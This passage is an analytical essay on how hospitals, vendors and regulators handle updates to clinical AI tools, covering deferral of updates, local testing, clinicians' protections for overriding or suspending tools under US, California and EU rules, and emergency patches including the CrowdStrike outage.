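Hatherley and Sparrow worry that clinicians who meet a subtly different system each time will struggle to know how far to trust it. They concede that doctors already cope with differences in equipment and procedure between hospitals, but argue that adaptive tools may change faster than people can adjust. This gives some support to deferral, which slows the changes at any one site. But deferral doesn't much help the doctor with two employers, who would benefit more from a version number next to each output.

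Hatherley and Sparrow point out that if a tool guides treatment itself, as in robotic surgery, a patient who moves between hospitals may face different risks from what is nominally the same system. They also warn that some copies could fall so far behind that they are effectively obsolete. If deferral is allowed, this would most likely happen at hospitals that keep postponing updates because they have no staff to test them.

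Federated learning can prevent copies of a model from becoming different at each hospital. It trains a shared model across many hospitals while each keeps its own data, so every hospital can have the same version. But some hospitals can't afford the computing equipment and standardised data this needs, and a model that suits the average hospital may suit few of them well. Hatherley and Sparrow note that a shared model can work best for the dominant group of patients, or for no group at all. Making every hospital update on the same day has the same weakness.

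### Should vendors have to support old versions?

Vendors have good reasons to resist deferrals. If a vendor releases an update every three months and lets hospitals defer for up to a year, it may have five versions in use at once. Its staff must answer questions about all five and write security fixes for each. Hatherley and Sparrow expect that monitoring many different copies would be expensive for makers, purchasers and regulators. They add that having more copies makes it more likely that one will fail catastrophically and undermine support for the rest.

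Old versions also keep their known faults, as Epic's first sepsis model did. A vendor could reasonably object to having to support a version it knows is worse, particularly if patients or their lawyers might later blame the vendor for the result.

The vendor's remaining worry is that deferral splits the safety data among versions. If an error occurs once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If five versions share the uses equally, each takes five times as long to reach that number. FDA's appendix includes a question about how the maker will track adverse events for different updates, and the answer gets more complicated with each additional version in use.

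This last argument is weaker than it looks, because deferral also makes it easier to tell whether the new version is worse than the old one. If every hospital updates on the same day and deaths then rise, the cause could be the update or a bad flu season. But if half the hospitals have waited, the vendor can compare the two groups over the same weeks. Deferral does still make rare errors in a single version harder to find. The comparison would be most reliable if the vendor chose at random which hospitals updated first, since hospitals that volunteer are likely to have better-staffed IT departments.

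Hospitals argue for deferral mainly because an update that improves a tool on average can still make it worse at some hospitals. Suppose an update raises the share of cases that a tool gets right by 3 percentage points at 90 hospitals and lowers it by 5 points at 10. The vendor can truthfully report an average gain of 2.2 points, but patients at the 10 hospitals are worse off. Differences like these are plausible, since the right threshold for Epic's sepsis model varies widely between hospitals. The hospital also has to answer to the patient when its staff act on a bad output, and it is hard to hold a hospital responsible for a change it had no chance to examine.

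A limited right to defer updates seems better than none, because most of the vendor's costs grow with the number of old versions and how long they stay in use, and a time limit on deferral restricts both. But the right is of little use to a hospital that won't spend the time testing the update.

### Can hospitals use the time?

Most US hospitals with predictive AI report some local testing. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy using data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that Paige Nong's team at the University of Minnesota analyzed the 2023 survey and found that 61% of these hospitals had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. These lower figures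 seem to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so the difference in definitions explains part of the gap between the studies.

The differences between types of hospital are much larger. The figures below, from Chang and colleagues, also appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after installation |
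|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Uses the market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The share of hospitals in larger systems that tested AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in a year, while the share among independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. A right to defer updates would therefore most help the hospitals that are already best protected.

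Even the higher figures probably overstate how many hospitals could review an update. The survey question was whether hospitals had evaluated their models, not whether they did so again when a model changed. A hospital that tested its sepsis score once, three versions ago, could truthfully answer yes. A hospital in a larger system could also count a test on patients from elsewhere in the system. About half of the hospitals invited took part. Of those that responded, 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

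According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip thorough testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical capacity or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. More time would not remove any of these obstacles. Money is probably a large part of the problem. Advisory Board (2025) reports that hospitals planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, with 6.8% at large systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market-research firm.

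In the same survey, 37% of hospitals had incomplete records of their data inputs and model versions, according to HIT Consultant (2025). A hospital that doesn't know which version it is running can't compare that version with the next one and may not be able to return to it.

Small hospitals could still use a short delay to count the new version's alerts for a week, which needs little expertise and would catch the worst surprises. Several hospitals could also pool their patient data to measure accuracy, which would shorten the year-long wait in the sepsis example. Each hospital would still need to set its own threshold, because pooled results would not show how many alerts its nurses would have to answer.

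### What a contract would need

Black Book's advice to hospital boards, as HIT Consultant reports it, is to contract for audit rights and require vendors to supply material that explains their models. That would help a hospital to judge an update but wouldn't let it refuse one. For a right to defer that works in practice, the contract would have to:

- treat a change to any hosted component, including an underlying general model, as an update
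- give the hospital access to the new version for silent testing before the switch
- keep the old version running, with security fixes, for a fixed period after the new one is available
- keep a working copy for rollback after the switch
- set out who pays for all this, and which faults are serious enough for the vendor to override a delay

A hospital that defers an update also needs access to the new version, which is easy to overlook. If the vendor keeps the old version running for three months but provides no way to run the new one alongside it, the hospital can learn very little about the update in that time.

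Many hospitals will struggle to get such terms. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record system. A hospital can't credibly threaten to replace its record system over the timing of one update. Large hospital groups have more bargaining power, and smaller hospitals might do better to negotiate together or ask for terms a large customer has already won.

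### When the old model disappears

A contract with the tool's vendor can't keep a general model available if another company owns it. This matters more as hospitals adopt text tools. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. About a third used it to draft discharge summaries, and a similar share used it to summarise charts for nursing handovers. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third-party developers. Some 29% reported tools they had developed themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think most of these are adapted commercial models, for example with changes to the model's instructions. A hospital that developed its own tool may therefore still depend on a model that another company can withdraw.

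Companies that host general-purpose models often offer a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same, and an undated name that always points to the newest version. A vendor that builds its tool on the undated name cannot control when the model changes. Using a dated version avoids this problem until the company retires that version.

The retirement date then limits how long everyone further down the chain can put off the update. Suppose the company gives 90 days' notice, and the tool's vendor takes 60 days to adapt its instructions to the replacement model and test the results. That leaves the hospital 30 days. If its review takes 45 days, it will finish 15 days after the old model has gone, even if its contract allows a deferral of six months. The vendor would be in breach of that contract, but the hospital might get compensation without getting the old model back.

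Reviewing a text tool can easily take that long, because there is no single number to compare. Clinicians have to read summaries from both versions and look for omissions and errors. At 10 minutes a pair, 200 pairs would take about 33 hours, and a serious omission that occurs once in 500 summaries would probably not appear in the 200 pairs.

Once the old model is retired, the hospital also can't roll back to it. If the replacement omits drug allergies, the hospital can ask the vendor to change the instructions or move to a different model, or it can stop using the tool. One protection is to build the tool on an open-weight model, which the vendor or hospital can download and run on its own computers for as long as the licence allows, without anyone else being able to switch it off. But somebody has to pay for the computers and maintain the system, and the model may be less capable than the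 best hosted ones. Most hospitals can more realistically demand that the vendor pass on a retirement notice the day it arrives, so that they can choose test cases and reviewers while the vendor is still adapting the tool.

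## Can clinicians stop using a tool without being penalised?

Clinicians can usually reject a single output from a tool, but few rules protect them if their employer penalises them for it. They have even less protection if they stop using the tool altogether. The hospital decides whether to switch a tool off for everyone, and EU law will sometimes require it to do so.

These acts differ in how many patients they affect:

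- A clinician overrides one output when she decides against it for one patient. For example, she gives no antibiotics after a sepsis alert because she has found another cause for the fever.
- She ceases to use the tool when she stops taking its outputs into account for any patient, perhaps because it has seemed unreliable since an update.
- The hospital switches the tool off when it stops the outputs from reaching anyone.

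Whether an individual clinician can stop using a tool depends partly on its design. Clinicians could stop using the first version of Penda Health's tool by not pressing the button. They could ignore the later version's red results but couldn't avoid seeing them.

### Which acts the rules protect

| Rule | Status | Overriding one output | Switching the tool off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US) | Senate bill | Would ban penalties | Would ban penalties for asking |
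| Assembly Bill (AB) 2575 (California) | Vetoed | Would have banned retaliation based "solely" on an override | Not covered |
| AB 1979 (California) | Law from 1 January 2027 | Hospital must take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgement | Not covered |
| AI Act (EU) | Applies to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028 | System must allow it | Hospital must do it on signs of risk |

None of them clearly protects a clinician who stops using a tool altogether.

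The broadest protection is in the *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025 and that has not become law. It would require employers to let professionals override a tool, defined as making a decision contrary to its output, whenever they judge it appropriate for the patient. Markey told a committee hearing that some nurses cannot override decision software without permission, the news site MeriTalk reported.

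That wording fits a nurse who looks at a sepsis score and disagrees with it. It fits badly if she has stopped looking at the scores, because she can't decide against a score she hasn't seen, and her judgement is about the tool rather than a patient. She could get much the same result by overriding every score, but she would have to look at each one.

The bill would protect a clinician who asked the hospital to switch the tool off, because it bans retaliation against anyone who seeks help with a concern about such a tool. It would also require each employer to set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review its policies on these tools. The committee would have to meet at least quarterly, which is not often enough to deal with a fault that appears overnight.

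The PATIENT AI Act, a newer Senate discussion draft from Bill Cassidy, would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis so that patients get better versions sooner, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). If it worked as intended, clinicians would more often face a version they don't yet know.

In California, AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when a tool informs care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break this rule. The law may discourage a hospital from ordering staff to follow a score, but a nurse whose manager gives her worse shifts after she overrides a tool would want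 a ban on retaliation and somewhere to complain. AB 2575 would have provided both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

From January 2027, a second new California law, SB 503, will require hospitals to monitor their tools for biased effects and reduce any they find, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Hospitals could sometimes switch a tool off to comply.

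Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard an output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a system they use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article forbids an employer to mark a nurse down for disregarding an output. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules for AI medical devices by a year, to August 2028. That date applies to devices that need an outside body's assessment, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The same amendments limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify which.

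Union contracts could fill some of these gaps, for example by letting nurses stop using a tool until someone has reviewed it. The Senate bill would leave these contracts in force. There is some demand for such terms. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes striking nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital carrying signs about AI, and reports a National Nurses United survey in which many members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes. The union campaigns against these tools, so its survey shows that nurses have complaints but not how often the tools are wrong.

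### Why California's bill failed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), as amended in June, would have banned retaliation "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on, the output" of a tool. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an official analysis of the April version, the bill's author argued that employers press health workers to defer to opaque tools and that workers then risk being blamed when the advice is wrong.

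According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The word "solely" was a weakness. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert and also finishes her notes late that day. If the hospital disciplines her and cites both, she would have to show that the late notes played no part in the decision. The Senate bill bans penalties imposed "because" of an override, and for complaints to the Labor Department it uses the burden of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that law, the worker has to show that the protected act contributed to the penalty. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without that act.

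Hospitals objected that AB 2575 protected workers too much. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter for a coalition that included physicians' groups, warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review. It argued that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. The association's *Bill Tracker* adds that the bill would have prohibited adverse action against a worker even when a patient was harmed.

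That seems overstated, at least for the June text, which protected only workers "using their professional judgment" and left their duty to meet the standard of care intact. A nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert without looking at the patient would probably have had no protection. The case is harder if she examines the patient carefully and still wrongly dismisses the alert. Newsom's point about expertise is a good one here, because whether her mistake was reasonable is a clinical question. A panel of clinicians could answer it before the commissioner decided whether the employer had retaliated.

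Cost was probably a smaller obstacle to the ban on retaliation than to the rest of the bill. The state expected enforcement of the ban to cost the labor commissioner a little over $300,000 a year. The University of California estimated its own costs at about $30 million a year, mainly for auditing every tool and extracting data from vendors. It made that estimate before the June amendments, which trimmed the disclosure rules. The amendments also removed a requirement to tell staff that they may override a tool, and staff who don't know they have that right are unlikely to use it.

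### Penalties other than discipline

The Senate bill lists many penalties besides dismissal, including heavier schedules, lost pay or promotion, poor evaluations and loss of admitting privileges (a doctor's permission to treat patients at a hospital). Some pressures can arise without any decision by a manager.

Productivity targets can make it harder to stop using a tool. Suppose a doctor stops trusting an AI tool that summarises records and reads the records herself, which takes 10 more minutes per patient, or two more hours a day if she sees 12 patients. If her target stays the same, she will miss it or go home late. The bill counts "inaction" that leaves a worker materially worse off as a penalty, but she would have to show that the hospital kept the target *because* she had overridden the tool, when it is more likely that nobody thought about changing it.

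Alert-compliance scores can penalise good practice more directly. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, at most 26% of the patients flagged by Epic's second sepsis model had sepsis. If a hospital scored doctors on how often they started sepsis treatment after an alert, a doctor who treated only the patients who had sepsis would score 26% at best. Scoring doctors on how often they examined flagged patients promptly would be fairer. Even that score may need resetting after an update, because if the new version raises more false alarms, staff will have more examinations to fit into the same shift.

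From July 2027, another California law, SB 947, will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based only on software output. A person will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This should prevent automatic discipline for a low score, but a manager who already wants to discipline someone may have little trouble collecting more evidence.

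The Senate bill would go further and ban the sharing of data on how often a particular clinician overrides a tool, with exceptions for informing patients and for legal proceedings. But override data can help hospitals find faults, as clinicians' override comments did in some of the cases Wright and colleagues collected. A hospital could still share totals, but perhaps not for a small ward, where colleagues could guess which clinicians had overridden the tool.

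### Liability for following and for ignoring a tool

Malpractice law generally requires a clinician to act as a reasonably careful professional would. She can therefore be liable for following a faulty tool, for example by sending home an obviously ill patient because the sepsis score is low, or for dismissing a correct alert without good reason. The Senate bill would not change this, because it expressly preserves malpractice claims over overrides.

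If a clinician expects more blame for one kind of mistake than for the other, she has a reason to depart from her own judgement. Let w be the chance, in her view, that an output is wrong. Let F be the penalty she expects for following a wrong output and O the penalty for overriding a right one, counting discipline and poor scores as well as lawsuits. Overriding is safer for her when w × F is greater than (1 − w) × O, which means when

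w > O ÷ (O + F)

Suppose a clinician wants to minimise the blame she can expect for wrongly following or wrongly overriding a tool. If the blame is equal, she will override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If she expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding, she will override only when she is at least 75% sure the output is wrong. She would then follow an output she thought had a 60% chance of being wrong, even though overriding it would be better for her patient if both mistakes were equally harmful. If she expects more blame for wrongly following, she will override some outputs she thinks are probably right.

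An update can increase the risk that clinicians are penalised for overriding a tool. A hospital that trusted the old version may treat overrides as suspect, and may keep doing so after the new version starts making different errors.

Vendors and hospitals can also use a clinician's power to override a tool against her. In a lawsuit over a faulty output, they may argue that her failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the causal link between their fault and the harm. If the court agrees, they are not liable. AB 2575 would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool, but they could still have presented evidence that the clinician shared the fault.

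Barring the defence makes particular sense after an unannounced update, because the vendor knew that the tool had changed and the clinician had no reason to doubt outputs that used to be reliable. The case against her is stronger if she had read a notice naming the patients affected. A hospital's position also gets worse if it keeps the tool on after staff report a problem, since it then knows about the risk.

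### What it costs to work without the tool

Stopping can harm patients if the tool was helping. Penda's tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16%. If Penda switched it off and its clinicians went back to the error rates of colleagues without it, diagnostic errors would rise by about 19% (1 ÷ 0.84) and treatment errors by about 15%. The increases might be smaller, because the tool seems to have taught clinicians to avoid some mistakes, or larger if they had come to depend on it.

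A 2023 experiment described in the California State Assembly's analysis gives a rough comparison between using a tool that may be faulty and working without it. Clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76–78% with a carefully designed model and 62% with a systematically biased one. Explaining how the AI had reached its answer did not solve the problem.

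Suppose a hospital thinks there is a probability p that its tool now behaves like the biased model. Taking 77% as the figure for a sound tool, the expected accuracy with the tool on is

77 × (1 − p) + 62 × p = 77 − 15p

This falls below 73, the accuracy without AI, once p exceeds 4/15, or about 27%. On these figures, a hospital shouldn't wait until a fault is more likely than not before suspending a tool, because a faulty tool lowers accuracy much more than a working one raises it. The threshold depends on the tool. The biased model was designed to perform badly, and a milder fault would justify suspension only at a higher probability.

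The calculation also assumes that clinicians perform as well without the tool as they did before it was introduced. If they have lost practice and would now get only 70% right, the threshold rises to 7/15, or about 47%. Loss of skill therefore makes suspension more harmful and gives the hospital a reason to keep a suspect tool running for longer.

Hospitals can't easily tell whether this has happened by comparing unaided work before and after a tool arrives. Workload may have risen in the meantime, or staff may now work unaided only on unusual cases. A more reliable method is to pick cases at random and have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the tool's output. No patient loses the benefit of the tool, and the clinicians get some practice. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 300 cases for measuring an accuracy near 73% to within 5 percentage points.

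### Accidental shutdowns and faults left running

The faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in effect suspended tools without anyone deciding to. The lead alert for two-year-olds was off for 850 days, and nobody arranged another way to remind doctors because nobody had chosen to do without it. The hospital might have managed well enough if staff had known the alert was off, because doctors can check for a missing lead test themselves.

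The antiplatelet fault produced about 3,700 extra alerts a day until the repair. This raised the daily total to less than four times its usual level, so the usual level must have been more than 1,200. If the hospital had suspended the alert until the repair, staff would have avoided up to three false alerts for each ordinary reminder they lost. That seems worthwhile for reminders about long-term heart drugs, most of which can probably wait a few days. It would be much less attractive for sepsis alerts, where a delay of hours can matter.

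Some faults call for a hospital-wide suspension because no individual clinician can see them. The Assembly's analysis describes a calculator from 2007 that estimated a woman's chance of a safe vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. A study published ten years later found that it gave lower estimates for Black and Latino patients than for similar white patients, and the analysis attributes extra caesareans to the calculator. Each estimate could have looked reasonable to the doctor reading it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many patients, so a right to override single outputs would have done little to correct it.

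### What a safe suspension needs

A hospital needs a fallback that works at the scale of the tool. Epic's second sepsis model scores each patient 96 times a day. If nurses on a 30-patient ward replaced it with a three-minute check of each patient every four hours, they would spend nine hours a day on checks and still check each patient only six times. The hospital would have to staff those hours, or accept fewer checks and concentrate on the patients at highest risk. In some cases it can use the old version of the tool instead.

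Staff have to know the fallback procedure before they need it. New doctors may never have worked without the tool, so the fallback will get weaker each year if a hospital relies on older colleagues to remember it. A short drill on each ward would show which forms are missing, which steps staff have forgotten, and how long the work takes.

The screen should also state clearly that the tool is off. Otherwise a blank space where a sepsis score used to be might falsely reassure staff, as the missing lead reminder may have done at Brigham. If the fault affects only some patients, such as those over 75, the hospital could suspend the tool for them alone, provided the message says so just as clearly.

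At any hour, reports of a problem must reach someone who can act on them. A repair can take weeks, as it did for the antiplatelet alert, but a hospital can switch an alert off before anyone understands why it is wrong. A hospital could give one person on each shift the power to suspend a tool for up to 72 hours, and have its committee confirm or end the suspension within that time. The time limit makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence.

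The hospital should decide in advance what would justify switching the tool back on. Otherwise, tired staff may accept the vendor's assurance that the fault is fixed, or the suspension may drag on because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. Suppose the fault made 1 output in 20 wrong for patients with kidney failure. If the repaired tool then gives correct outputs for 59 such patients in a row, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 20. Testing it on 59 patients from across the hospital would be much less useful, because few of them would have kidney failure. The hospital can run the test in silent mode, and it should tell clinicians if the repaired tool behaves differently from the version they used before.

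### Should the right to stop be unconditional?

An unconditional right would let any clinician stop using any tool, for any reason and for any length of time, without penalty. The argument against such a right is that patients would be exposed to more errors if their doctor gave up a tool that reduces them. Patients don't usually choose who treats them, and they wouldn't know that their doctor had stopped using the tool.

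A clinician might also stop using a tool for a poor reason. A nurse could easily get tired of false sepsis alerts, for example, even if the updated version gives fewer of them than the old one. If many nurses stopped responding to the alerts, the hospital would lose much of the benefit of a sound update.

The reply is that a hospital can't make people use a tool well just by requiring them to use it. Clinicians at Penda often failed to act on correct feedback from the first version, even when they had asked for it. A nurse who expects a penalty for ignoring alerts can click "acknowledge" and carry on. Penalties may also discourage staff from reporting faults, and hospitals depend heavily on those reports.

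The objection is strong against giving individual clinicians a permanent right to stop using a tool, but weak against a temporary right. A reasonable rule would protect clinicians whenever they override the tool after assessing the patient or honestly report a fault. It would also let them stop using the tool while the hospital investigates their report, as long as they use the agreed fallback. If the hospital finds the tool sound, it could require them to resume looking at its outputs, though they would remain free to disagree with any of them.

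That rule needs a deadline for the review, or a hospital could leave the report unread and the clinician without a decision. If the hospital misses the deadline, her suspension of the tool should continue, since the delay isn't her fault. But small hospitals with few technical staff would miss it most often, and their patients could then go without a good tool for months because nobody had time to check it.

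## When should a fix be installed without warning?

An urgent security patch can usually be installed without warning clinicians, provided it leaves the tool's outputs unchanged. A fix that changes the outputs should be installed without warning only if leaving the tool unfixed during a notice period would endanger patients and switching it off would endanger them more. This will be rare, because a hospital can often suspend a tool for a few days while someone checks the fix. The US, EU and UK rules on urgent fixes mostly concern what makers must tell regulators, and none guarantees clinicians advance notice.

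### Three kinds of emergency

An emergency patch may be a response to any of these problems:

- Attackers are using a security hole in the tool.
- A fault in the tool makes its outputs dangerous. For example, a dosing tool starts to read weights in pounds as kilograms, so it suggests 2.2 times the right dose.
- Something outside the tool changes and its accuracy suddenly drops, as can happen after an update to a scanner.

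In each case, the vendor or hospital can patch the tool, roll it back to the previous version or switch it off. The times below are rough estimates.

| Problem | Response | Speed | What remains unknown | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole | Patch | Hours if a fix exists, otherwise days or weeks | What the attacker has already done, and whether the patch has side effects | Usually nothing, or a restart |
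| Security hole | Roll back | Minutes to days | Whether the old version has the same hole | The old version's outputs |
| Security hole | Switch off and disconnect | Minutes | What the attacker has already done | No outputs |
| Dangerous outputs | Patch | Days or weeks | Whether the fix creates new errors | Different outputs for some patients |
| Dangerous outputs | Roll back | Minutes to days | Whether the old version has the fault too | The old version's outputs, including its old errors |
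| Dangerous outputs | Switch off | Minutes | How well staff manage without the tool | No outputs |
| Loss of accuracy | Patch | Days for a new threshold, weeks or months for retraining | Whether the tool now flags the right patients | More or fewer alerts |
| Loss of accuracy | Roll back | Minutes to days | Whether the old version copes any better | The old version's outputs |
| Loss of accuracy | Switch off | Minutes | When the tool will be usable again | No outputs |

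Rolling back seldom helps against an attack, because the previous version usually has the same vulnerability. Cutting off access is faster. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) gives the example of a device that can work safely without the hospital network, so its maker tells hospitals to block unauthorised access from that network. A hosted tool needs a connection, so disconnecting it means doing without it. Hiding its outputs from clinicians isn't enough, because an attacker could still use the running software to reach other systems. FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, from February 2026, warns that a vulnerability in a seemingly low-risk device can put other devices at risk.

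Attacks on specific medical devices appear to be uncommon. FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists security alerts from 2013 to January 2025, and in each case the agency knew of no patient injury or death and no deliberate attack on a specific device in clinical use. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because staff would probably mistake a tampered risk score for an ordinary error. Attacks on whole hospitals can do great damage. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average downtime of more than 24 days when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems.

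A fault that makes outputs dangerous can be hard to confirm quickly. MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* says that harm from such software is most likely to be indirect, for example through the medical decisions people make with it. If a patient gets too much of a drug, the cause could be the dosing tool, the prescriber or the infusion pump. Someone has to find the cause before a patch can be written. Rolling back the last update requires only a good guess that it is to blame, and the software can be switched off without any guess about the cause.

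When a change outside the tool causes the problem, rolling back the tool usually won't help, because the tool hasn't changed. Staff may be able to undo the outside change instead, for example by returning a scanner to its old software. If they can't, the quickest patch is a new alert threshold. After a change like the mammography update described earlier, a new threshold could bring the number of women flagged back to normal within days. It would take much longer to find out whether these were the right women, because some cancers are found only months later.

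### Do the rules require notice before or after a fix?

| Rule | When the regulator must hear | When users must hear |
|---|---|---|
| US: section 524B on device security | Before authorisation, through a general plan | No set time |
| US: FDA's 2016 guidance (not binding) | Report not enforced if the maker meets certain conditions | Within 30 days of the maker learning of the hole |
| US: rule on reporting corrections | Within 10 working days of starting the correction | Not covered |
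| EU: medical device rules | Before the action, except in urgent cases | Without delay |
| UK: rules in force since June 2025 | Before the action | When the maker takes the action |

*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones "as soon as possible out of cycle". They only have to make the patches available, not tell users before one is installed, so the section doesn't determine how soon a hospital installs them. It took effect in March 2023 and applies only when a maker submits a device for authorisation, so an older tool may fall outside it until its maker needs a new one.

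FDA's 2026 guidance asks each maker to set and justify its own timeline for patches, and to plan how it will tell customers about forthcoming ones. The specific time limits come from the 2016 guidance, to which FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* still refers makers for advice on patching. That guidance asks makers to judge how easily someone could exploit a hole and how badly patients could be hurt. If the resulting risk is unacceptable, FDA calls it uncontrolled, and the maker must normally report the vulnerability. FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if all of these conditions hold:

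1. Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event linked to the hole.
2. Within 30 days of learning about it, the maker tells customers, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for fixing it.
3. Within 60 days, the maker distributes a fix that it has tested.
4. The maker belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

Both limits run from the day the maker learns of the hole, so a maker that finishes a patch on day 3 could install it first and tell customers later. The maker has to tell customers at least a month before the fix arrives only if the fix takes all 60 days.

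The reporting rule covers model faults as well as security holes. *Reports of corrections and removals*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a maker to report a correction to FDA within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. A correction includes modifying a device without moving it, so an emergency fix to the dosing tool would count.

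The eCFR's *General Provisions* exempts updates that only improve performance from reporting to FDA, but these are hard to distinguish from safety corrections. A retrained sepsis model that misses fewer cases could be an improvement or the correction of a dangerous fault, and a company has reasons to prefer the first description. The definition of a risk to health includes temporary or medically reversible harm, so an improvement could also count as reducing such a risk. A maker that decides not to report a correction must keep a written justification, which FDA can inspect. FDA can also release the reports it receives, without trade secrets, so a hospital may be able to learn afterwards why its tool changed.

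In the EU and the UK, an action a maker takes to reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already in use is called a field safety corrective action, and the maker tells users about it in a field safety notice. Except in urgent cases, EU rules require the maker to report the action to the regulator in advance and to submit the draft notice. The UK tightened its rules in June 2025, according to MHRA's *Medical devices*. The law firm Kennedys' *UK's Strengthened Post-Market Surveillance Requirements for Medical Devices* says the maker must report to the MHRA before acting and send a notice to all known users when it acts. MHRA's *Table of key changes* (2025) adds that the maker must send the proposed notice to the regulator before customers see it.

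These European rules come closest to a check before installation, but the advance information goes to the regulator. Neither the rules in the table nor FDA's guidance on change control plans covers decision support that isn't a medical device or, in general, a hospital's changes to its own alert threshold.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack, to millions of Windows computers at once. The update made computers crash, and staff had to repair each one by hand because they couldn't do it remotely. Falcon isn't clinical AI, but the episode is good evidence that software meant to protect hospitals can disrupt care when a bad update spreads quickly.

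Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their public internet addresses every three hours and checking whether the number that responded was far from normal. They also tested the interfaces through which other software exchanges data with Epic's record system.

Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring fetuses and opening patients' records. Another 169 were operational, such as staff scheduling systems. More than half of the services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. On the day of the update, the researchers recorded 128 outages of the interfaces to Epic's system, compared with an average of 6 a day in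 the previous two weeks. The median interface outage lasted 5.1 hours. In the address scans, most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48.

The count of 759 may include a few coincidences, since some hospitals would have shown an unusual scan on any day. It may also miss disruptions, because the researchers couldn't easily see systems behind firewalls or in the cloud, and their data came largely from hospitals that use Epic. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients.

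During the interface outages, a sepsis tool that got its laboratory results and vital signs through an affected interface would have received no new data, even if its own software was sound. If it kept displaying the last score, a nurse might not have realised that the score was hours old. A tool should therefore show when it last received data.

An update to a hosted AI tool can also reach every customer as suddenly as CrowdStrike's did. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of hospitals first, about 8 of the 759 would have had disruptions, and the crashes would have shown that something was wrong before the rest received it. The fault also disabled the computers that staff needed to reach to undo it, so the means of reversing an emergency patch shouldn't depend on the patched software working.

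A bad fix is more dangerous in clinical AI because the fault can be harder to notice than a crashed computer. If a hurried fix made a sepsis model score some patients too low, every screen would keep working. Clinicians are slow to notice missing alerts, so the fault could last much longer than the CrowdStrike outages did.

Slow patching is still risky. After a successful attack, normal systems are unavailable for an average of 24 days, more than 100 times as long as the median interface outage. A hospital that delays every patch to avoid another outage like CrowdStrike's could easily end up worse off.

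### Security patches and model fixes

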